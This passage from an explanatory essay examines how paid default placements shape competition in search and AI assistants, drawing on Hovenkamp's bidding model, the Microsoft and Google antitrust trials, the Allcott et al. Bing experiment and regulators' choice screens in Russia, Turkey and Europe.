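The claim that payments make phones cheaper is easier to test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Apple expected $50 in default payments from each new iPhone owner. It could then afford to cut its price to attract new owners. But Google pays Apple a share of the revenue from searches, and Hovenkamp cites a study in which more than 80 percent of iPhone sales went to people who already had an iPhone, whose searches were already earning Apple its share. If only one in five extra buyers is new to the iPhone, the $50 supports a discount of about $10. Some distributors have no price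 to cut, such as Mozilla, whose Firefox browser is free.

Hovenkamp also cites *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025), which studied regulators' changes to search defaults in Europe, Russia and Turkey. He reports that it found no evidence that phone prices rose. The European result is weak evidence, because Google lost less than one percentage point of market share there and phone makers' income from search may hardly have changed.

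Google's Gemini contract with Samsung fits the claim better because it pays a fixed amount per device. Samsung receives another payment for each Galaxy it sells, even if the buyer is replacing an older Galaxy that came without Gemini. The incentive should fade as more buyers replace phones for which Samsung has already been paid.

Some distributors depend on the money. Mozilla reportedly gets most of its revenue from Google. Judge Amit Mehta declined to ban the payments in the search case partly because a ban posed a "substantial risk of harm" to device makers, carriers and browser developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*.

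A revenue share also gives the distributor a reason to keep users on the default. In the example, the phone maker gets about $2.67 for each user who stays with the incumbent and nothing for one who leaves, so it gains by making the setting that changes the default hard to find. A fixed fee would remove that motive. Either kind of payment discourages the phone maker from building its own assistant, which would have to earn $240 million, or $6 from each of the 40 million people who follow the default, just to replace the lost income.

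Apple's case suggests that default payments can discourage a distributor from building a competing product. According to the remedies opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), Apple's Eddy Cue said, when asked, that he couldn't disagree with the court's earlier finding that Google's payments discouraged Apple from building a search engine. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who co-founded the failed search engine Neeva, testified that the payments "basically freeze the ecosystem in place."

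Hovenkamp's model suggests that a leading search engine may pay to be the default to keep a potential rival from entering the market. A monopolist earns more than two competing engines earn together, so the leader can always pay the potential rival more than it would make by entering. Yet Hovenkamp doubts that this alone should concern antitrust authorities, unless Apple promised to limit its own search engine. He argues that people normally approve when a customer gets better terms by threatening to compete. That argument is hard to apply here because Apple gets the better terms, while the people who would have used its search engine get nothing unless Apple passes the money on.

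### What changes for AI assistants

Hovenkamp's model assumes that serving users costs nothing. That is a reasonable simplification for traditional search, but an assistant uses a lot of computing power to produce each answer. Kshirsagar cites reports that OpenAI's operating costs exceeded $5 billion in 2024, mostly for the computing behind ChatGPT's answers. That figure is old and doesn't give a cost per user, so the table uses invented numbers to show how the cost of serving users affects bidding. It gives the results of the same auction at different yearly costs per user, assuming the rival doesn't improve later.

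| Cost per user | Incumbent's highest bid | Rival's highest bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $400 million | $240 million | Incumbent pays just over $240 million |
| $3 for both | $280 million | $120 million | Incumbent pays just over $120 million |
| $6 for both | $160 million | Nothing | Incumbent pays almost nothing |
| $6 for the incumbent, $1 for the rival | $160 million | $200 million | Rival pays just over $160 million |

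If both firms face a cost of $3, the gap between their bids stays the same, but the phone maker's income halves because the losing bidder's profit sets the price. At a cost of $6, the rival has no reason to bid. But a rival with a much cheaper model can win even if it earns less revenue from each user. Costs can also make being the default a burden. Apple and OpenAI reportedly paid each other nothing for ChatGPT's place in Siri, so OpenAI paid for the position by covering the cost of answering Siri's users.

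Assistants can earn money from subscriptions as well as advertising, and American Action Forum's *AI-Driven Search a Game Changer* describes Google and Microsoft pursuing both for AI search. Subscriptions earn much more per payer than advertising earns per user, but from far fewer people. If a default brought an assistant new users and 2 percent of them paid $20 a month, the developer would earn an average of $4.80 a year per new user, before any app-store commission. These users may be less likely to subscribe than others, because someone who pays $240 a year for an assistant has probably thought about which one she wants and may well have chosen it without the default.

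A developer that relies on subscriptions should bid less for a default than one that can also sell advertising to casual users. This favors Google, which has a mature advertising system while its competitors are still building theirs, as Forrester's *Google Goes All-In* notes. Subscriptions do help challengers in another way, because an assistant's developer can attract users with free months of a paid plan. A new search engine can't offer a discount because search is already free, as a ProMarket article observes. Apple can also earn something when a user leaves Siri for a rival, because it takes a cut of App Store subscriptions.

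Santesteban argues that defaults may matter more for AI answers than they did for search, because a developer learns more from a conversation than from a click. It sees whether the answer satisfied the user, what she asked next and sometimes what she bought. In Hovenkamp's terms, η would be higher. The default would then move more users, but the market would also be closer to the point where people gain from sharing one product. Santesteban's argument therefore does more to support the claim that paid defaults entrench a leader than the claim that they harm users. He treats the size of the learning advantage as still to be measured.

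Under model supply, the developer has no default to bid for and instead wants a fee from the distributor, like the one Apple reportedly pays Google for Gemini. The distributor should pay at most the profit the model adds to its business or the cost of building a comparable model, whichever is lower. Developers compete by asking for lower fees.

A leading developer may still accept a low fee to keep a rival out. If supplying the model would help the rival improve and cost the leader $150 million in later profit, as in the example, the leader could cut its price by up to that amount. How much the rival would learn depends on whether the contract lets it see what users ask. Google presumably learns little from what people ask Siri, because Apple runs the models itself.

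## What did antitrust trials show about defaults?

Firms seldom publish estimates of how many people follow a default, but two American antitrust cases made some of those estimates public. The US government and groups of states sued Microsoft in 1998 over its web browser and Google in 2020 over search, and the courts found against both companies. Trials let outsiders see contracts, internal emails and sworn testimony that they otherwise wouldn't. But the judges had to decide whether the companies had broken the law, which doesn't require measuring exactly how much a default affects people's choices.

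### Microsoft and Internet Explorer

In 1995 most people who browsed the web used Netscape Navigator. Microsoft worried that developers would start writing programs that ran in the browser, on any computer, and that people would then need Windows less. It gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, but its executives doubted that a free and comparable product would be enough. One of them, James Allchin, wrote in December 1996 that "once people are used to a product it is hard to change them."

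Microsoft concentrated on the two channels that gave people a browser without any effort. PC makers pre-installed software, and internet providers gave subscribers the program they needed to get online. Microsoft required PC makers to ship Internet Explorer with Windows and signed contracts with the largest internet providers.

Microsoft's most important contract with an internet provider was with America Online (AOL), then the biggest. In March 1996 AOL agreed to build its software around Internet Explorer and to keep rival browsers to no more than 15 percent of the copies it shipped. AOL could link to a page where subscribers could download Netscape Navigator, but it could not tell them how to find the page or suggest that Navigator worked with AOL. Microsoft gave AOL free software, engineering help and an icon on the Windows desktop, where AOL competed with Microsoft's own online service.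 Under a later agreement Microsoft also paid AOL 25 cents, up to a limit, for each subscriber who moved to the new version of AOL's software. AOL began prompting subscribers to upgrade every time they logged off.

Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson, who tried the case, compared providers using data from AdKnowledge, a firm that delivered web advertisements and recorded which browser displayed each one. AOL owned CompuServe, the provider in the last row.

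| Subscribers of | Internet Explorer's share, January 1997 | August 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers with no restrictions | about 20% | about 30% |
| All providers | 22% | 49% |
| AOL and CompuServe | 22% | 87% |

Internet Explorer's share was nearly the same in both groups at the start, so an existing preference among AOL's subscribers can't explain the final gap. If the share would have risen 10 points everywhere without the contracts, as it did at unrestricted providers, the contracts added about 55 points at AOL and CompuServe. Microsoft's own research also found a large gap at the end of 1997, when Internet Explorer had more than 60 percent of use among subscribers of providers that made it the default and less than 20 percent among the rest.

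But the default alone probably accounts for less than the full 55 points. AOL also hid the alternative and pestered people to upgrade, and its software worked most smoothly with the browser built into it.

The subscribers differed too. Jackson described AOL's as less experienced than the average internet user and unlikely to bother installing another browser. Providers whose customers cared about Navigator also had more reason to refuse Microsoft's terms, so the people most attached to Navigator would end up in the unrestricted group. They might have kept using it whatever the default.

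Internet Explorer improved a great deal in 1996, and Judge Jackson accepted that its share would have risen much less if it hadn't. He found that by late that year the average user couldn't see a significant difference between it and Netscape Navigator. Better quality can't explain the gap between providers by itself, because people at every provider could get the same improved browser, but it probably strengthened the effect of the default. People have little reason to leave a default that is about as good as the alternative, and downloading the alternative over a telephone line took a long time and often failed. Installing a rival assistant on a phone today takes seconds, so the AOL figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect now.

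AOL kept Internet Explorer as its main browser even after agreeing in November 1998 to buy Netscape for $4.3 billion in stock. Microsoft had made clear that it would otherwise remove AOL from the Windows desktop, which had brought in about 970,000 new subscribers the previous year, or 11 percent of the total. AOL's executives told their board that moving subscribers to Netscape's browser would change the two browsers' market shares from about 50–50 to 65–35 in Netscape's favor.

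That forecast implies that nearly all of AOL's subscribers would have switched browsers when AOL did. They made up a little over a third of Internet Explorer's users, or roughly 17 percent of the market, and the executives expected 15 percentage points of market share to move. The estimate is somewhat credible because the executives were explaining to their own directors why they would give up the gain. It also suggests that they believed their subscribers, including the many who had switched to Internet Explorer within the previous two years, used whatever browser AOL supplied.

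Microsoft also failed with a prominent placement. In 1997 it added the Channel Bar, a strip of links to news and entertainment sites, to the Windows desktop. Publishers expected so much traffic that one, PointCast, signed a contract priced at $10 million for the first year. Few people used the strip. When Microsoft let PC makers switch it off, nearly every major one did, and Microsoft dropped the feature. A default could decide which browser people used because they needed one to go online, but putting a strip of links on the desktop didn't make people need it. People who have no use for an assistant may likewise ignore an assistant button on their phones.

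Estimates of Navigator's share also varied with the method of counting. A survey that Microsoft relied on put the share at a steady 55 or 56 percent from the first to the third quarter of 1997, while the AdKnowledge records showed it falling from 75 to 56 percent. Jackson gave the survey no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions or guessed, and because Microsoft's own executives believed that Navigator had started above 80 percent.

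In June 2001 a federal appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly through its contracts with internet providers. The court removed the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, because he had talked to reporters about the case, but it left his findings of fact in place. It also settled a question of proof that decided much of the later case against Google. The government had to show only that shutting out a young rival was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly. It did not have to prove, as Microsoft argued, that Netscape's Navigator browser would have weakened Windows if Microsoft had behaved lawfully. Otherwise, a firm could escape the law by eliminating rivals before anyone could tell how they would develop.

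### What Google bought

The case against Google went to trial in September 2023. On August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained two monopolies, in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. Google handled almost 90 percent of US searches in 2020, and almost 95 percent of those on phones.

Mehta found that Google paid $26.3 billion for default positions in 2021, nearly four times all its other search costs combined, including the engineers and computers that produce the results.

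Google paid Apple the most for default placement, giving it part of the advertising revenue from searches in Safari. The companies kept the rate secret until Kevin Murphy, an economist testifying for Google, accidentally disclosed in open court that it was 36 percent. Apple could and did list Bing and other search engines in its settings menu, but it could not make any of them the default, even for some users or some kinds of search. The Justice Department's lawyer told the court that in 2007 Apple wanted to let some Safari users choose between Google and Yahoo, and that Google refused to share revenue without the default.

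Google used two contracts that worked together on Android phones. Under one, a phone maker that wanted Google's Play Store, where Android users get their apps, had to accept a bundle of other Google apps, including Chrome and the search app, and put Google's search box on the home screen. Google charged nothing for the bundle, and no phone maker in the United States thought it could sell an Android phone without the Play Store.

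This license left phone makers free to add a second search box from another company, but none did, because two search boxes clutter the screen and confuse buyers. PC makers in the 1990s had a similar reason for not adding a second browser, since they paid for the support calls from confused customers. Requiring one product can therefore keep out its rivals even when the license allows them.

Google paid Samsung, Motorola and the big mobile carriers a share of search revenue if they agreed not to pre-install or promote a rival search engine. Judge Mehta looked at how this affected Branch, a start-up whose software searched inside the apps on a phone. Samsung was interested in the software but, for fear of breaking its contract with Google, restricted it so that its results didn't lead to the web. Branch was a small company with an unfamiliar product, and it might have failed anyway. Still,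 the example shows how a contract about search engines can affect a product that nobody had in mind when the parties signed it.

The contracts covered about half of all US searches. Apple's accounted for 28 percent, the Android contracts for 19.4 percent, and those with Mozilla and other independent browsers for 2.3 percent. Another 20 percent went through copies of Chrome that people had installed themselves, where Google is the default because it makes the browser. The remaining 30 percent or so started somewhere that didn't have Google as the default.

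Google objected that the 50 percent figure exaggerates the contracts' effect because it includes everyone who would have picked Google from a menu. The objection is right as a matter of economics, since the contracts must have redirected fewer searches than the figure includes. Mehta used the full figure because the appeals court in the Microsoft case had measured the reach of exclusive contracts the same way.

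### How many people would have left?

Microsoft's Edge browser gave the court an example of what happens when Google isn't the default. Bing is the default there and has about 80 percent of searches, compared with around 6 percent of the whole US market.

We can't tell from this comparison how many people the default moves. Suppose that 100 people buy Windows computers, which come with Edge. Eighty of them prefer Google and install Chrome. Of the 20 who stay with Edge, 16 like Bing and the other four change the setting to Google. Bing then has 80 percent of searches on Edge, although the default hasn't changed anyone's choice. Now suppose that the 16 have no opinion about search engines and would have used Google if Edge had opened it. Bing's share on Edge is still 80 percent, but this time the default accounts for all of it. The truth is probably in between. To learn more, researchers would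 have to observe the same people before and after a change of default.

In 2020, Google staff modeled what would happen if Apple replaced Google as the default search engine. They projected that Google would lose between 60 and 80 percent of its searches on iPhones, and between $28.2 billion and $32.7 billion in net revenue. Google had a strong commercial reason to get this right because the answer affected how much to pay Apple. Still, Google had been the Safari default since the iPhone came out, so its staff had to assume how many people would switch back. A team that favored renewing the contract might also have chosen higher estimates. The forecast is good evidence of what Google believed, but weaker evidence of what iPhone owners would have done. Mehta used it to show that Google understood how valuable its defaults were.

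Mozilla's Firefox browser was the trial's only example of a large group of Americans losing Google as their default. In November 2014 Mozilla signed a five-year contract with Yahoo, whose results came largely from Bing. Mitchell Baker, who led Mozilla, testified that Yahoo had promised at least $375 million a year when Google was offering $276 million. Yahoo also agreed to show fewer ads.

The web-traffic firm StatCounter measured a rise in Yahoo's share among American Firefox users from about 10 percent in November 2014 to about 28 percent in January 2015, while Google's share fell from about 82 percent to 64. Google therefore kept about 78 percent of its earlier use on Firefox, either because people had quickly changed the default back or because they went to Google's site directly.

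In January 2015, Google also showed Firefox users a message on its own pages asking them to make Google their default again. A smaller search engine that lost a default would gain little from such a message, because few people would visit its site and see it.

Many users who had moved to Yahoo later returned to Google. Baker testified that the change had been a failure and that Yahoo had not delivered the search experience it promised. In November 2017 Mozilla ended the contract early and made Google the default again. Google argued that the episode proved users want Google and will leave a browser that gives them something worse.

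The episode supports Google on that point, with some qualifications. Yahoo was a weak product in those years, so the Firefox case is closer to a test of a poor default than of a good rival. Mozilla may also have had a financial reason to leave. Recode, a technology news site, reported in 2016 that if Yahoo was sold to a buyer Mozilla didn't accept, Mozilla could leave and still collect the yearly payments until 2019. Verizon bought Yahoo in June 2017, five months before Mozilla left. Firefox was losing users both before and after the change, so its decline is weak evidence about Yahoo.

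For every $100 of revenue from Safari searches, Google kept $64 and paid Apple $36. If it had stopped paying and lost the default, it would have kept all the revenue from the people who came back. On those searches alone, the contract was worth its price only if Google expected to lose more than 36 percent of them. With a loss of 60 percent, the low end of its forecast, Google would have kept $40, which is $24 less than it kept by paying Apple. With a loss of 22 percent, as on Firefox, it would have kept $78, which is $14 more.

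Google kept renewing, so it expected iPhone users to be much less likely to return than Firefox users, or it was paying for something else as well. Both are plausible. Firefox users had already chosen their browser and were on computers, where typing another address is easy and people do it more than on phones. Google was also paying to keep searches from a rival that might have improved by answering them, and to give Apple a reason not to build a search engine. The calculation leaves out the cost of answering searches, and including it would raise the threshold above 36 percent.

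### The study of worse results

In 2020 Google studied how worse search results would affect its revenue and found that it could make search significantly worse without losing any. Mehta treated this as one of the clearest signs of monopoly power. In a competitive market, a firm that lets its product get worse loses customers to its rivals, just as it would if it raised its price.

Revenue is an unreliable measure of whether people are satisfied with a search engine, though, because when results are poor, people may search again or click on an advertisement that is the most useful thing on the page. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described a Bing test in which a bug showed some users very poor results. Searches per person rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per person by more than 30 percent. Kohavi and colleagues expected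 people to gradually leave if Bing got worse, and warned against judging a search engine by its short-term revenue.

A finding that revenue would hold up doesn't prove that people would stay for good. Google is better protected than Bing against a slow loss of users because its default contracts bring it new ones whenever someone buys a phone. But the study doesn't separate that protection from other reasons for staying. People might not notice that the results were worse, or they might notice but believe that every other search engine was worse still.

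Mehta found that Google had the same freedom in advertising, where it raised the prices of its text ads without considering what its competitors charged, and advertisers kept buying. This is consistent with Hovenkamp's model of a leader that holds the default.

### Why winning on quality was no defense

Google mainly argued that distributors chose its search engine because it was the best, and it had good evidence. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that there was "no price that Microsoft could ever offer" for Apple to switch to Bing. Mozilla had tried another search engine and returned to Google. Millions of Windows users had installed Chrome on computers that came with Edge and Bing.

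Mehta accepted much of this. He wrote that Google had hired thousands of skilled engineers and made shrewd decisions, and that the result was "the industry's highest quality search engine". American law doesn't punish a firm for becoming a monopolist by having a better product, but it forbids any monopolist, including one with a better product, to protect its position by shutting rivals out.

The judge reasoned in part that Google's quality depended on its contracts, because search engines improve with use. Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on phones. It trained some of its systems on 13 months of user data, which would take Bing more than 17 years to collect. If the contracts kept those searches away from Bing, they caused some of the quality gap that Google cited to defend them.

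The argument is weakest on how much of the gap came about this way. Google already had about 80 percent of US searches in 2009, when it had been the default in Safari for several years. The record contains no period in which Google competed at today's scale without paid defaults, so nobody can compare its results with and without them. Google also argued that extra data helps less once a search engine has enough. Mehta agreed that the benefit shrinks but found that data still matters a great deal, especially for rare searches and on phones, where rivals have the least data.

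He found that the contracts also discouraged investment. A new search engine had to persuade investors to back it even though about half the market was closed to it from the start. Distributors that might have supported a new search engine had to weigh doing so against the money from Google.

Google's other defense was that rivals could compete by bidding for the same contracts. Mehta didn't think the bidding was competitive. Microsoft had offered Apple all of Bing's revenue from Safari searches, and Apple still expected to earn more from a share of Google's. To win, a rival would have needed to match Google's quality and advertising income, and it had little chance of doing either without the searches that the contracts sent to Google. Mehta also rejected Google's claim that the contracts benefited consumers.

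Mehta applied the standard from the Microsoft case, under which it was enough that the contracts could reasonably appear capable of contributing significantly to Google's monopoly. He therefore did not have to decide how many people would have used Bing without them. The strength of the link between the contracts and the monopoly mattered more when he chose remedies in the *Memorandum Opinion* of September 2025, because a court has less reason to break up a firm or ban its payments if the firm might have stayed dominant without them.

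## How much do defaults change what people use?

The Google trial did not settle how many people follow a default. In 2024, Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment with Google and Bing users to find out, and to estimate how much switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs each contribute to Google's position.

### The experiment with Google and Bing

The researchers recruited Americans between March 19 and April 2, 2024 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online research. Participants had to be on a desktop or laptop computer and use only Chrome or only Edge on it. An extension that 2,354 people installed recorded which search engine they used, from two weeks before the experiment until two months after it began. The analysis covers the 1,461 who kept the extension to the end and met the other conditions, such as having one clear main search engine beforehand. All but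 65 were Google users, whom the researchers randomly divided into four groups.

| Google users | Number | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Explained how to change bookmarks | about 1% |
| Active choice | 149 | Asked which search engine people wanted as their default and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Paid trial | 1,059 | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 22% |
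| Changed default | 136 | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 40% |

The 22 percent leaves out people for whom the researchers also altered Bing's pages, in a separate test described below.

People asked to choose were told the decision was theirs and taken through the settings step by step. The 1.2 percent who moved to Bing were about two people out of 149. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 5 percent, which would still be a small shift.

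Paying people to use Bing changed far more people's choices. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31 percent during the two weeks, which means many people hardly cared which search engine they used. Others cared a great deal, since the share was only 64 percent at $10 and 74 percent at $25.

After the two weeks, the researchers asked the people in the paid trial to choose again, and 33 percent of those who had switched for $10 kept Bing. People who accept money to leave Google may have liked it less to begin with, so a fair comparison must include everyone who received an offer, even those who refused it. The figure for that whole group is 22 percent, as the table shows, against 2.5 percent for people who had to choose without a trial.

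Of the people offered $10 to change their default search engine to Bing, 81 percent accepted. They got no reminder to change it back. Among those who made the change, Bing still had 66 percent of searches after one week, 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months.

The Bing users behaved differently. When the researchers asked them to choose, 14 percent moved to Google, and a paid trial of Google made no further difference. They apparently already knew what Google was like, but the two groups had only 32 and 33 people, so it is hard to be sure.

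### Telling the three explanations apart

A person who is still on Bing after two months may like it, have forgotten about it, or not want the bother of changing. Allcott and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing the groups.

The comparison between active choice and control provides most of the evidence on switching costs. If the bother of changing the settings had been holding people back, those given help with the settings would have switched, but hardly anyone did. The model's estimate of the switching cost is 0.4 cents per two-week period, with an upper limit of 3.4 cents. At the discount rate used in the earlier worked example, that is equivalent to a one-off cost of 40 cents, or $3.40 at the upper limit. The evidence for low switching costs is weaker than these small numbers suggest, because few Google users thought Bing was better, so most had no reason to switch even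 if it was easy.

Inattention explains the gap between the changed default and the paid trial. Both groups had used Bing, but the researchers asked only the people in the paid trial to choose a search engine afterwards. In the changed-default group, Bing's share of searches was 73 percent during the two paid days and 40 percent at the end. That is roughly the drop to expect if about 35 percent of people never thought about the choice again and stayed at 73 percent, while the rest settled at 22 percent, Bing's share when people have to choose after a trial. The full model estimates that 34 percent of people were inattentive, with a range from 20 to 41.

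Some people stayed on Bing even though they would want to be paid $25 to use it for two weeks, so they had good reason to change back. The researchers therefore reject the idea that people rationally ignore a choice that matters little to them.

People's own explanations are less clear. In an exit survey, 42 percent of those who had kept the changed default said they forgot to change back or that it was too much effort, and 38 percent said they preferred Bing. "Too much effort" sounds like a switching cost, but the published figure combines it with forgetting. In an earlier ProMarket article, the researchers put this combined group at 44 percent and described all of them as having simply forgotten.

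The evidence on mistaken beliefs comes from comparing the paid trial with active choice. Before the trial, the typical Google user on Chrome would have had to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks. Afterwards, the amount was $2.99. This 21-cent drop changed many decisions because so many people were close to indifferent between Google and Bing.

For some people in the paid trial, the researchers' extension also secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page, so that the best link was usually at the bottom. After two weeks, these people rated Bing's links only slightly worse than they had before. Google users had therefore expected Bing's links to be nearly as bad as Bing's results in reverse order. People who used normal Bing raised their rating of its overall quality by about a third of the gap they had seen between it and Google. They still thought Google was better overall,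 but they now slightly preferred Bing's AI chat, having preferred Google's before the trial.

Learning may not be the only reason people kept Bing after the trial. Of those who kept it, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it (they could give both answers). Getting used to Bing may make someone value it more even if their earlier beliefs about it were correct. Allcott and colleagues tested versions of their model based on habit and got almost the same market shares. The distinction between learning and habit therefore matters little for predicting how a policy would change Google's share, but it matters more for deciding whether people who stay with Google are making a mistake.

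### What different policies would do

The researchers then adjusted the mix of Chrome and Edge users to match the American desktop market and used the model to simulate policies. Consumer surplus here means how much better off users are in dollars, based on the payments people would accept to use one search engine instead of the other.

| Simulated change | Google's share | Change in points | Consumer surplus per user per year |
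|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | | |
| Everyone knows how good both are | 79.7% | −9.2 | +$0.32 |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 89.1% | +0.2 | +$5.47 |
| Both, with no switching costs ("no frictions") | 75.8% | −13.1 | +$5.92 |
| Choice screen in Chrome only | 87.6% | −1.3 | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −38.8 | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | −14.8 | +$0.06 |
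| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | 0.0 | +$0.01 |

Removing all the frictions together has a larger effect than the sum of removing each one, because most people have two reasons to be on Google and removing one leaves the other. Among Chrome users, 2.7 percent would pick Bing if they had to choose today, and 18 percent would if they also knew what Bing was like. But a third of Chrome users never think about which search engine to use, so correcting everyone's beliefs without asking them to choose would give Bing only about 12 percent, two-thirds of the 18.

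If everyone had to choose a search engine, Google's share would rise slightly, because more Edge users would leave Bing than Chrome users would leave Google. Users would benefit almost as much as if there were no frictions, though nearly all of the benefit would go to Edge users who already preferred Google. A regulator could therefore help users considerably without making the market more competitive.

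Making Bing the default everywhere would cut Google's share by almost 39 points, and the average user would lose the equivalent of $73 a year. Most of the loss comes from people who strongly prefer Google and never switch back. The researchers capped the strength of anyone's preference at $25 per two weeks, the highest payment they had offered. With a cap of $50, the loss would be about $110, so the estimate depends partly on an assumption about people whose preferences were too strong for the experiment to measure.

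The delayed choice screen avoids this loss because Bing is the default for only two weeks. Google's share falls by about as much as it would with no frictions. But users gain only six cents a year, since the inconvenience of the trial nearly cancels the benefit of a better-informed choice. The case for the policy rests on what more competition might bring later, such as better products and cheaper advertising, which are not in the model. The case also assumes that two weeks is enough time for people to learn, and that they get a new computer, and so repeat the trial, every six years. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the policy would be hard to put into practice.

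Microsoft could also pay people to use Bing instead of paying browsers to make it the default. In the simulation, paying people $10 every two weeks would cut Google's share to 51.7 percent, about what it would be if Bing were the default everywhere. This would cost $260 a year for each person who used Bing all year, and the researchers note that people might open several accounts to collect more.

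None of these simulations allows for a response from Google, which could show fewer ads or, as it did with Firefox users in 2015, ask people to come back. Allcott and colleagues expect such responses to make the changes in market share smaller.

### How much does more data help?

Judge Mehta thought Google's search data gave it a large advantage. Allcott and colleagues tried to measure this advantage with Bing's records. They tracked 43,991 search terms that nobody had entered in the previous year, measuring over the next year how often people clicked the top result as searches for each term accumulated.

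A simple count would mislead, because people who search for a new term in its first days differ from those who search for it later. Someone who looks up a news event on the first day wants to read about it, while someone who looks it up a month later may only want to check a date. The researchers therefore used only the changes in clicks caused by Bing putting a different result at the top.

They found that each doubling of the number of searches raised the share of people who clicked on the top result by roughly half a percentage point, so each further half point takes twice as much data as the last. They estimate that if Bing had all of Google's data, its click rate on the top result would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

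In the simulation, data sharing has almost no effect on Google's share because Bing would improve only a little, and most people don't use Bing, so they would never find out. Even if everyone knew how good both search engines were and had no other frictions, sharing the data would lower Google's share by only another 0.2 points.

The estimated effect of data sharing is the most uncertain part of the work, as the researchers acknowledge. They studied new search terms and had to extrapolate to popular ones. The estimate covers data about searches and clicks, but leaves out other advantages of size, such as a larger index of the web. The experiment also did not precisely measure how much people care about better results. Reversing Bing's results lowered its share by 3.4 percentage points, but the true effect could have been anything from zero to about 9. Even when the researchers assumed the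 strongest response their results allowed, data sharing had much less effect than giving people experience of Bing.

### How far to trust the experiment

The participants were younger than American adults overall (an average age of 36 versus 48) and more likely to have a college degree (58 percent versus 33 percent). Adjusting for age, income and education made little difference to the conclusions, but it cannot correct for the possibility that people who take paid surveys respond more strongly to a $10 offer than other people do. The study also excluded anyone who used several browsers on the same computer, and these people would have been the most likely to try something new without encouragement.

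The study covers only desktop computers, so its estimate of negligible switching costs may not apply to phones, where people also search from places other than a browser, such as the search bar on an Android home screen.

Several of the researchers have ties to Google or Microsoft. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research. Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research group that Microsoft funded. Microsoft also supplied the Bing records but, according to the ProMarket article, had no right to review the paper. Each company can cite a result in its favor, the 1.2 percent for Google and the 33 percent for Microsoft.

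The researchers also committed to their main comparisons before collecting the data. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2024) published mock-ups of their planned tables and figures, filled with simulated numbers, in *Pre-Analysis Plan*. They planned for about 2,000 people to finish and 1,461 did, which is one reason some estimates are imprecise. Allcott and colleagues released the first version of the results in January 2025, and some of its slightly different figures still circulate, such as a fall of 17 points for the delayed choice screen, later revised to 15.

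### Other experiments

An earlier survey experiment by Omar Vásquez Duque came to similar conclusions. He had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, either choose a search engine or start with a default. Making people choose had a small effect on market shares, and mistaken beliefs about rivals contributed a lot to Google's lead. The experiment covered a single task in a survey, whereas Allcott and colleagues watched people's everyday searches for two months, but the agreement between the two methods is reassuring.

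Companies with something to gain have reported larger effects. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes on privacy, tested menus on 12,000 people in three countries. It concluded that a menu on phones could cut Google's share by 20 percent in the United States, 22 percent in Britain and 16 percent in Australia, according to Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020). Putting Google on the last page of the menu made no significant difference. Mozilla tested browser menus in 2023 and found that they changed what people picked, and that the order and presentation of the options mattered. Its participants, too, used a simulation rather than setting up their own phones.

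New Android phones in Britain began to show a choice screen in March 2020. In an early draft of their study, Decarolis and colleagues estimated that Google's share there fell by about half a percentage point, less than DuckDuckGo had forecast. Most phones in use had never shown the screen, which explains some of the difference but not nearly all of it. People are probably more willing to pick an unfamiliar search engine in a test than on a phone they will use for years.

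An experiment on iPhones could fill the biggest gap in the evidence. *Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes a study with fifteen conditions, six on computers and nine on iPhones. The iPhone experiment uses Shortcuts, Apple's automation tool, to change Safari's default search engine, and tracks the effects through participants' exported browsing history. Some participants choose from a menu of five search engines, others get the same menu with Google last or without Google, and others have DuckDuckGo set as their default. A second phase tests whether any change lasts.

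Comparing the menu without Google to the ordinary menu would show how many iPhone owners go back to Google when doing so takes some effort. Google's staff had to guess this number when they forecast the loss of the Safari contract. Kandula and colleagues were collecting data in September 2025 and do not appear to have published results since.

### What happened when regulators stepped in

Decarolis and colleagues studied three places where regulators acted against Google's defaults on Android phones. In Russia, from 2017, phones showed a menu with Google and two local search engines, Yandex and Mail.ru. In the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), new phones showed a menu from March 2020. In Turkey, Google had to loosen its contracts from August 2019 so that phone makers could choose another default, but phones did not show a menu.

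The table gives Google's average share of searches on phones in the 18 months before and after each change. The comparison group is European countries where regulators hadn't acted.

| Place | Google before | Google after | Comparison countries before | Comparison countries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEA | 98.5% | 98.2% | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Russia | 67.1% | 58.0% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| Turkey | 96.8% | 86.5% | 95.4% | 95.8% |

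Relative to the comparison countries, Google's share fell by about 10 points in Russia, 11 in Turkey and 0.2 in the EEA. In the published article, which uses a fuller statistical model, Decarolis and colleagues estimate the effect at more than 10 points in Russia and Turkey and less than one in the EEA. Yandex gained nearly all of the share Google lost, rising from 31 to 40 percent in Russia and from 3 to 12 percent in Turkey.

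To see whether some other cause had hurt Google in Russia and Turkey at the same time, Decarolis and colleagues checked surveys of anti-American feeling and found no rise that matched the timing. They also considered Ukraine's ban on Yandex in May 2017, which may have led some Ukrainians to disguise their location and appear in the data as Russians. Even if all of Yandex's Ukrainian users had done this, it would account for only about one point.

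### Why Europe's screen did so little

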